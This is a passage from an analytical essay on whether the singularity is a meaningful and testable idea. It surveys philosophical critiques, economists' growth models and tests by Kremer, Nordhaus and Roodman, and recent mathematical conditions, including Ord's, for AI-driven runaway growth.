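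The better reply is that an explosion requires growth in whatever ability produces better AI, and doesn't need general intelligence to begin. Chalmers noted that a system far below the human level overall could start the series if it had that ability. Shanahan (2012) likewise kept the term AI+ but relied less on a "notional scale of intelligence".

Even so, AI research requires a mixture of abilities, including writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A machine that became a hundred times better at writing code might still choose poor experiments, and then its G′ would not keep up with its programming skill. And even if ability at AI research grew explosively, ability at diplomacy or medicine might not follow. Chalmers calls this second kind of failure a correlation obstacle, and considers it an open question how closely abilities are correlated.

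### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, adapts Eden's three elements. He requires a singularity hypothesis to include a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. In his version, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, and the break comes when machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people control human destiny.

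For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He attacks the assumption that fast growth will continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. Mere exponential growth may not be enough, since at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. He gives five reasons for doubt:

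- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow everything down. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process is only ten times faster.
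- Growth runs into physical constraints, such as the heat in a circuit, the cost of factories and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

The bottleneck argument seems the hardest to answer, because it requires only one slow step, and building factories is an obvious candidate. The argument about ideas is less decisive. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, which took eighteen times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. But chips improved about three-million-fold in that time, so if the researchers had been machines whose number or speed rose in step with the chips, research effort would have grown far more than eighteenfold. The example shows that progress gets harder,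 but not that the difficulty grows faster than self-improving machines could improve.

The argument about computing power depends on how we measure the gains. The chess and Go results are in Elo points, and as Ord showed, a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The same results can therefore count as slow or fast growth, depending on a choice of measure that Thorstad leaves to the reader. (He suggests in a footnote that intelligence might be how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposed.) Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement, and says that nobody has supplied one. METR has since come close. In 2025 it reported that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it is still unclear whether task length measures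 intelligence.

Thorstad sets aside complaints about definition in his paper, but he also makes one. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He reasonably asks his opponents to say what sense of "intelligence" would make this true and still support their conclusions.

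Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average human would have designed nothing important, even though the difference in their ability was fairly small. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that proportionality lasts through many generations of machines. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Replacing intelligence with design ability, as the argument with G permits, doesn't fix the example, because Turing's computers could not design anything and the gap between Turing and an average designer may not have been small.

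In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models intelligence, I, as growing at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement. If machines do the designing, effort is proportional to I, so constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom's example instead sets recalcitrance at 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as machines get better. Then I′ = I², up to a constant, and I becomes infinite in finite time. He derives 1/I from the assumption that machines double in capacity every 18 months under constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant and that better chips are not the same as greater intelligence, either of which is enough to undermine the derivation.

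Thorstad says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, though his reasons support the more cautious conclusion that nobody has given good enough grounds to believe it. Neither conclusion makes the hypothesis ill-defined. A perpetual motion machine is well-defined, and physicists can prove that nobody will build one because they know what it would have to do. If "general intelligence" had no meaning, evidence about drugs and transistors couldn't count against the hypothesis. A critic can consistently say that every precise version of the Singularity is false and that the vague versions can't be tested, but not that the same version is both meaningless and refuted.

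### Literal, metaphorical or nonsensical

The philosopher Melvin Chen tried to cover all the possibilities in "A Trilemma for the Singularitarian", published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2023. His target is anyone who believes that the Singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act to make it beneficial or at least harmless. Chen argues that the concept must be literal, metaphorical or nonsensical, and that each option is bad for the believer:

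- If it is literal, the Singularity is an artefact of the mathematics and will probably never occur in nature.
- If it is metaphorical, the data don't support it over its rivals, because they fit an S-curve as well as an exponential.
- If it is nonsensical, the believer's claims are meaningless.

Chen recommends dropping the concept altogether.

One of his examples of a literal singularity is water going down a drain. A simple formula makes the water's speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so the speed becomes infinite at the centre, which can't happen. If the water moves at 1 centimetre per second when it is 10 centimetres from the centre, the formula gives 10 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre. Real water does speed up as it approaches a drain, so only the infinity is an artefact of the formula. A believer in the singularity can therefore accept what Chen says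 about the literal case and still predict a very large, finite acceleration.

Chen anticipates this. He accuses Chalmers, who admits that physics rules out the infinity, of wanting it both ways, and says that anyone who retreats to a finite claim has moved to the metaphorical case. That seems right, but the retreat weakens the concept less than Chen suggests. His objection to the metaphorical case is that existing data can't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve. But two hypotheses that fit the same data so far are both meaningful if they predict different things later, so his objection is a reason to be less confident that a singularity will happen, rather than a problem with the concept.

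It also affects only believers who extrapolate a trend. Chen finds it hard to imagine an equally influential argument that doesn't extrapolate, yet he discusses Good and Chalmers, whose argument is about what machines could design. Chalmers rejected extrapolating from hardware to predict when AI would arrive. His conclusion is compatible with an S-curve that levels off far enough above the human level.

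Chen's argument is stronger when he asks what the metaphor means. Believers often say only that some technological event will radically alter civilisation, which is too vague to measure. They can accept the metaphorical reading only if they replace the metaphor with a stated condition. Hanson did this by using "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from past trends. Chen compared him to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that a word means whatever he chooses, but unlike Humpty Dumpty, Hanson gave his definition before using the word. Chen can still object that another word would be less confusing.

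Chen gives little independent argument for the remaining case, the nonsensical one. He says that claims containing a nonsensical notion can't be falsified and are therefore pseudoscience by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard. But Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of statement, and he denied that it was a test of meaning. For example, "Somewhere there is a machine more intelligent than any human" is not nonsense, even though it is hard to falsify because nobody can search everywhere.

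### Prophecy and faith

Popper's attack on historicism, the belief that history follows laws which let us foretell its course, bears more directly on the dispute. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished prophecies from technological predictions. A prophecy, such as a forecast that a typhoon is coming, describes something people can't prevent. A technological prediction, such as a statement that a shelter must be built a certain way to survive a typhoon, describes what will happen if people do something. He accepted prophecies about eclipses but thought prophecies about history were a mistake.

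*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the Singularity on the border between technological prediction and prophecy, since people regard it both as a product of human ingenuity and as proof of the limits of human reason. The predictive and prophetic parts are fairly easy to separate. Chalmers's third premise is a technological prediction, because it concerns what would follow if people built AI+ and leaves open the possibility that they choose not to. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is closer to prophecy. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claims that the law makes the Singularity inevitable.

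Popper had objected to such laws three years before von Foerster and his students published their equation. He argued that they are really trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. His example was population growth, which he said might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

Popper also argued that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge scientifically, because anyone who could would already have it. This is a serious problem for Solomonoff's forecast, which needed a date for the discovery of a general theory of problem solving. It is less of a problem for Moore's law, because we can predict how many transistors a chip will have without knowing how engineers will fit them in.

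A prophecy can still be refutable. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". If people can still do even one task that no AI can at the end of that year, he will be wrong. He also forecasts that in 2045 people will have multiplied their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with machines, but without a unit of effective intelligence, nobody could tell a billionfold increase from a millionfold one. A claim that the Singularity will come eventually, with neither a date nor a measure, can never be refuted.

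In the 2012 volume by Eden and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and his co-authors Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that belief in the Singularity is fideistic, meaning that people hold it on faith. They said that neither rational argument nor empirical evidence supported this belief well enough, and they compared it with belief in religious miracles. They did not conclude that the Singularity would never happen.

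This is a charge against believers, not against the concept. Someone can believe on faith that a particular lottery ticket will win, and the claim is still precise. Bringsjord himself treated the intelligence explosion as precise enough to disprove. In a commentary on Chalmers, he argued that ordinary computers can never create machines able to compute things that no ordinary computer can, so they can never create AI++. Chalmers replied that AI++ doesn't have to be that kind of machine. As far as anyone has shown, the abilities of mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all within what an ordinary computer could do, so abilities well beyond Einstein's may be too.

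The accusation of faith is closest to true for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers suspected that his whole argument depended on it, offered Turing as his main evidence, and was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it. But where AI systems do AI research, people can test the thesis by measuring how much better each generation is at the work and whether the next generation improves by as much.

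## 1993 to 2021: economists' tests for an economic singularity

There is no agreed measure of the intelligence that is supposed to explode, but statisticians publish annual figures for economic output, the value of everything a country or the world produces. Economists who asked whether output could explode began with the population figures behind the 1960 doomsday equation.

### More people, more ideas

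Von Foerster and his students had suggested only loosely why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Kremer (1993) gave a more exact reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

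Kremer turned this into two equations, in which p is population and A is the level of technology:

1. A′/A = gp, where g is the inventiveness of an average person. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
2. p′/p = (A′/A)/(1 − α), where α measures how strongly output rises when more people work the same land. Kremer assumed that population always grows until income falls back to a fixed level. With α at two-thirds, a technology 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people.

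Substituting the first equation into the second gives p′/p = gp/(1 − α). The growth rate is proportional to population, so p′ is proportional to p², and the population follows a hyperbola.

The economist Charles Jones objected that technology need not improve by a fixed percentage per inventor, since each invention might add only a fixed amount. Kremer also worked out that case, in which the population p has a growth rate proportional to roughly p^(2/3), so p′ is proportional to roughly p^(5/3). Because the exponent is still above 1, the population still becomes infinite in a finite time.

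Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. If the model were exactly right, the last column of this table would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
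| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The ratio varies twentyfold before 1500, but the figures for that period are partly guesswork. Between the first row and 1960, the population rose 24,000-fold and its growth rate rose almost 7,000-fold, whereas under exponential growth the rate would have stayed constant.

Many things have risen over the past million years, so a shared upward trend is weak evidence that population caused the inventions. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact, such as those of Australia and Tasmania after the sea separated them. The societies that began with more people had faster technological change. There are only a few such cases, but they test the causal claim more directly. The model doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer today, because ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example,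 is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere.

A more general version of Kremer's model can explain why population growth slowed, which the doomsday equation could not. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise in the meantime, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Higher output then no longer leads to a larger population. Output could still continue to accelerate if something other than people started to supply the ideas that improve technology.

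### Two kinds of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019; first circulated in 2017) distinguished two things economists might mean by a singularity. Trammell and Korinek define both in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound over time, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

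Suppose two economies each start with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 2 per cent a year. The growth rate doubles every 25 years in the first economy and every time output doubles in the second.

| Year | Type I: output | Type I: growth rate | Type II: output | Type II: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 2.06 | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 4.3 | 6% | 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 8.7 | 8% | no value | no value |
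| 100 | 50,000 | 32% | – | – |

The first economy follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing, and the second follows a hyperbola, like Kremer's population. After 25 years an economist could hardly tell them apart. The claim that "growth is exploding" could therefore describe either one, although only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

Aghion and his co-authors also explained why neither might happen. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, after looms, steam engines and computers, and applied an argument by the economist William Baumol. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. The players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep buying both, a growing share of spending goes to whatever has improved least. Growth then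 depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", in the words of the 2017 working paper.

The growth rate of an economy is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by how much people spend on each. If computing improves by 50 per cent a year and accounts for 2 per cent of spending, it adds one percentage point to growth. If computing becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to 1 per cent, the same improvement adds half a point.

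This may be why a century of automation left growth fairly steady. Each newly automated task raises machine owners' share of income, but the falling price of tasks already automated lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out.

The argument requires at least one essential task that machines cannot do. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that the argument fails if AI can do all cognitive work. It also becomes much weaker if AI does research, because that research might find a way to automate the remaining tasks.

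### Nordhaus's six tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus used measurements to address the dispute. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) described the hypothesis as the idea that computing and AI "will cross some boundary", after which growth rises rapidly as improvements cascade through the economy. For his projections, he defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. An economics journal published the final version of the paper in 2021.

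Whether this can happen depends on how easily computers and software, which Nordhaus calls information capital, can replace other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If firms then use 20 per cent more computing for each worker, the elasticity is about 2, and computing's share of their costs rises. If they use only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is about one half, and the share falls.

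If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of production, and its rapid improvement eventually drives the whole economy. If it is below 1, that share shrinks towards zero, and even enormous improvements in computers eventually make little difference, as in Baumol's argument. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.

Consumers can also substitute, by devoting a larger share of their spending to goods that become cheaper. But across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 onwards, Nordhaus found that the categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed growth by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Even strong substitution by consumers would only raise growth to the rate of the fastest-growing sector, so Nordhaus concentrated on production.

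In his main simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on an earlier draft, noted that the economy accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth speeds up because information capital helps to produce more information capital, and this loop makes up a growing share of the economy. In the limit the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so this is a Type I explosion. Wages are growing by 200 per cent a year in year 80, although by then almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

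Nordhaus derived five predictions from the model and added a sixth test in case official statistics were missing the improvement. He applied all six to the United States.

| Variable | What a singularity requires | What Nordhaus found | Result | Date at the current pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous | None |
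| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rising; 80% marks the take-off | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than a century away |
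| Productivity growth outside the computer industry | Rising, if statistics understate the progress of computers | No broad rise | Negative | None |

So the economy passed two tests weakly, failed three and gave an unclear result on one. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's tests are the most thorough attempt by any economist to make the Singularity measurable, and most of them could have produced the opposite result. His projected dates are much weaker than the tests. He extended a linear trend in capital's share of income to estimate when it would reach 80 per cent, but the hypothesis predicts that such changes speed up. His date therefore applies only if the change does not accelerate.

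The 80 per cent threshold comes from the simulation, in which growth passes 20 per cent a year at about that point. It depends on the simulation's elasticity of 1.25, which the first test could not confirm. Nordhaus also applied the 80 per cent figure to information capital's share of all capital, a different quantity from capital's share of income.

Later data have changed the results only slightly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence for a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, much the same two that Nordhaus had found positive. Growth in output and productivity was rated neutral.

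Even a slow rise that merely continued can count as strong evidence, because the researchers compare each indicator with what they would expect if its trend had stopped in 2010. The notes on both indicators describe a historical trend continuing rather than accelerating.

The Stanford researchers dropped three of the six original tests, two because they were too difficult to measure regularly. They dropped the third, the ratio of capital to output, because they could not tell which way it should move. Nordhaus expected capital to rise faster than output, but roughly the same hypothesis could predict the opposite, since each machine in an automated economy might eventually produce so much that output rises faster than capital. If so, the slow fall in the ratio that Nordhaus counted against a singularity could be a sign of one.

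### Twelve thousand years of output

Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in recent American data, while Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied world output since 10,000 BCE. His series, in 1990 prices, starts at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019.

Before 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so output estimates for that period are largely population estimates multiplied by a constant. Most of the long output series therefore rests on the same kind of evidence as the doomsday equation, which is population data. The historians who compiled the early population figures said that they had sometimes, though "not often", "just pulled numbers out of the sky".

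Roodman's main innovation was to include chance. In his model, output today determines a range of possible outputs tomorrow, rather than a single value as in an ordinary growth equation, and a random shock determines which one occurs. Each step starts from the result of the last, so a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. The model also allows growth to rise with the level of output, if that fits the data better. Roodman ran the model thousands of times from 10,000 BCE. In one run, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

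Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, starting from the output of 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. That range describes the uncertainty in estimating the median and assumes that the equation has the right form, which is the most doubtful part. Roodman called the prediction impossible.

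He tested the model's fit by simulating output at each date using only earlier data, then comparing the simulations with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model could explain. All four output figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations.

The misfit is clearer in growth rates than in totals. Roodman also drew a smooth curve for world output that reaches 500 trillion dollars in 2037, 30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and infinity in 2047. Following that curve requires growth of about 2 per cent a year in the mid-1960s, 3 per cent in 1990, 6 per cent in 2019 and almost 9 per cent in 2026. Actual growth fell from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent now. Total output still stayed close to the curve until about 2019 because the rapid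 growth of the 1960s had put it ahead. World population also stayed close to its own curve for a time after its growth slowed.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Roodman's model leaves out the fact that slow periods tend to persist. Given about 40 years of relative stagnation, the commenter expected any explosion to come at least 20 to 40 years later than the model implies.

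*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues, offers a deeper explanation. If new ideas become harder to find, a steadily growing population produces only steady growth. Super-exponential growth then requires extra output to produce extra people, as in Kremer's model, and in rich countries it no longer does. On this account, the hyperbola fit past growth because of this feedback loop, which has since broken. It would apply again only if extra output could produce another kind of researcher, which is the idea behind the growth models that economists now apply to AI research.

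### Choosing a threshold

A forecaster can avoid infinity by specifying a growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year and asked how likely it was by 2100. In a draft report quoted by Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current rate. Kurzweil mostly avoids such numbers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

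These definitions have nearly everything a testable definition needs: a quantity, a measure and a condition. If growth stayed below the threshold until 2100, a forecast with that deadline would be refuted. But nothing in economics makes 30 per cent special. At 20 per cent a year, output doubles every 3.8 years and grows sixfold in a decade. At 30 per cent, it doubles every 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold. The world economy has never grown at close to either rate.

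Growiec and Prettner give a reason to expect rates of this size. If machines did all the work, output could grow as fast as computing power, which they estimate could grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Their forecast of where growth might settle doesn't make that rate the boundary of a singularity.

The choice of threshold matters less when growth accelerates more sharply. On Roodman's smooth curve, growth passes 20 per cent in about 2037 and 30 per cent in about 2040, so economists who preferred different thresholds would agree within about three years. If the growth rate instead started from today's 3 per cent and doubled every 25 years, it would take 68 years to reach 20 per cent and 83 to reach 30. Economists could then disagree for 15 years about whether a singularity had happened, even if they agreed on all the growth figures.

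The definition also has to specify which economy must grow this fast and for how long. Guyana's output grew by about 60 per cent in 2022 because it had begun pumping large amounts of oil. Requiring world output to grow at this rate for several years would exclude growth from oil discoveries and recoveries from recessions.

Current growth is far from either threshold. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it every 23 years. Fortune (2026) reported estimates that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the gains from AI were becoming visible.

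They may be, but productivity also grew at about that rate for 25 years after the Second World War. Part of the evidence was a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so the same output is now attributed to fewer workers. Five months later, the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs rated productivity growth as neutral. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day.

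### Intelligence without growth, and growth without intelligence

Machines far more intelligent than people might barely affect economic output. Their owners could keep them in a laboratory, or governments could forbid firms to use them. The machines might prove every open conjecture in mathematics, which would add almost nothing to output because theorems aren't sold. Even if firms used them everywhere, construction and clinical trials might still limit economic growth.

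Official figures could also miss part of the change. Statisticians value goods at market prices, so a free service that replaces an expensive one can reduce measured output. Nordhaus's sixth test addresses such errors only where businesses use the technology to produce other goods or services. If a free AI doctor treated people at home, the benefit would not appear as higher productivity in any industry.

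Output could also surge without any increase in intelligence. People in Kremer's model are as inventive as their ancestors, and growth comes entirely from there being more of them. If firms could build robots that did every job as well as an ordinary worker, and those robots could build more robots, output might grow by 30 per cent a year even if no machine were more intelligent than its designers. Vinge would not have called that the Singularity. Growiec and Prettner might, since they use the term for a state in which the economy no longer needs human input. Their definition would also cover an automated economy that had stopped growing.

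Someone who sees the Singularity as an event in intelligence can still use economic growth as evidence for it, provided they state in advance how long growth may take to follow. The delay may be long, since firms needed decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors. Without a limit on the delay, slow growth could never count against the claim that the Singularity has already begun.

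## 2025 and 2026: the exact conditions for runaway growth

Kremer's hyperbola stopped describing the world once extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restart that feedback loop, because better software lets a company run more artificial researchers on the chips it already has. In 2025 and 2026, several groups worked out when this would cause runaway progress, and Ord stated the condition most exactly.

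### Where the exponent comes from

The models start from A′ = kAʳ, which blows up whenever r is above 1. Ord traces r to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for research done by people:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as A rises, so with a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

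Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do, and let C be the amount of computing. The number of artificial researchers is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

A′ = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If C is fixed, this becomes A′ = kAʳ with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth blows up when λ is larger than β, meaning the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the rising difficulty of the research. If λ is 0.5, for example, a β of 0.3 gives r = 1.2 and growth blows up, while a β of 0.7 gives r = 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

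In this model the machines become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. There is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β), which stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. If efficiency (A) doubles every year while research effort (L) doubles every two years, λ must be twice β.

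Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared these growth rates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They estimated the pace of software progress from evidence in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. In their model, this means progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

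Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* later modeled the first jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. As the paper acknowledges, it and the earlier report both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues made in 2024, so its conclusions are not independent support for that report.

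Past growth rates are also less useful for estimating timing than for determining whether r is above 1. The ratio of λ to β is the same when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 as when λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but r is 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. If k and the starting value are both 1, the modeled quantity becomes infinite after 2 units of time in the first case and 10 in the second.

Software is only one possible feedback loop. AI could also design better chips or help build more chip factories. The rough research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate loops.

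*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops. In its model, discoveries in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop would. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this, provided that machines took over the remaining tasks fast enough. As with the doomsday equation, the equations can hold no later than the date at which they reach infinity.

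### The blow-up condition

Progress need not depend on a power of A at all. Ord therefore considers the general equation A′ = f(A), where f is any rule that turns the current level of A into a rate of growth. To find out whether A becomes infinite, we add up the time that the climb takes. A small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

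A blows up if f(A) is positive at every level from A₀ upwards and this integral is finite. Ord calls the second requirement the blow-up condition. Kendiukhov had already written down the same integral in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020).

Splitting the climb into doublings shows how the integral behaves. In this table, A starts at 2, and "log" means the natural logarithm.

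| Time taken by | A′ = A | A′ = A log A | A′ = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.125 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.0625 |
| First 10 doublings | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.4995 |
| First 1,000 doublings | 693 | 6.9 | just under 0.5 |
| All doublings | infinite | infinite | 0.5 |

If A grows at a rate of A², it reaches infinity in only half a unit of time. At a rate of A log A, the doublings also get faster, so growth overtakes every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. The hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth of a unit and the thousandth about a thousandth, so the total time grows without limit, like Yampolskiy's series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … The solution, A₀ raised to the power eᵗ, is a double exponential, the kind of curve that Kurzweil fitted to computing.

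The same equation shows why f has to be positive. If A starts at 1, log A is zero and A never grows.

The gap between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow. Multiplying the growth rate A log A by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth, and multiplying by log(log(log A)) as well gives quadruple exponential growth, but A stays finite at every finite time in both cases. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the integral finite, so A blows up. For example, if A starts at 2, A′ = A(log A)² blows up after about 1.44 units of time.

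Ord gives an example of how real growth might fall into this gap. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another's work. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had used the same reasoning in his 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. But Ord concedes that duplicated work or increasingly difficult research could easily push growth out of the gap.

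A quantity can also stay small until just before it blows up. If A′ = e^A and A starts at zero, A becomes infinite at t = 1, but it is only 4.6 at t = 0.99 and 13.8 at t = 0.999999.

### Rounds that take time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. AI companies work in rounds. They design, train and test a system before it can help to build its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a continuous equation to work well. The steps in AI research may last months or years.

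Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous equation A′ = A² reaches infinity after one year, but the version in rounds never does, because only finitely many rounds finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

A bigger gain per round doesn't make A infinite in a finite time. If each round adds e^A instead, the fourth round produces a number with more than ten billion billion digits, but it is still finite. Shortening the rounds doesn't make A infinite in a finite time either if they never fall below some minimum length, as in the earlier case of chips that take at least three months to manufacture.

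Ord warns against confusing the generation time (the length of a round) with the doubling time. In the example with A², the doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about a month in the fifth and continues towards zero, while the generation time stays at a year. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might wrongly expect growth to reach infinity in a finite time.

For A to become infinite on some date, infinitely many rounds must fit before that date. Rounds that take ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on all fit into one year, but rounds that take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would take forever, even though they also become as short as we like.

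Ord's theorem combines these observations: A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. The proof has three steps:

1. If the lengths have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any date, so A is finite on that date.
2. If the gains have a finite sum, A never passes a fixed ceiling, no matter how many rounds there are.
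3. If the lengths have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one, every round finishes by the date equal to the total length. For any level we name, some round takes A past it before that date, so A passes every finite level in time.

The theorem has some odd consequences. Ord compares a loop with enormous gains and one with tiny gains:

| | Enormous gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round n | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
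| Effect of round n | multiplies A by 2^A | adds 1/n to A |
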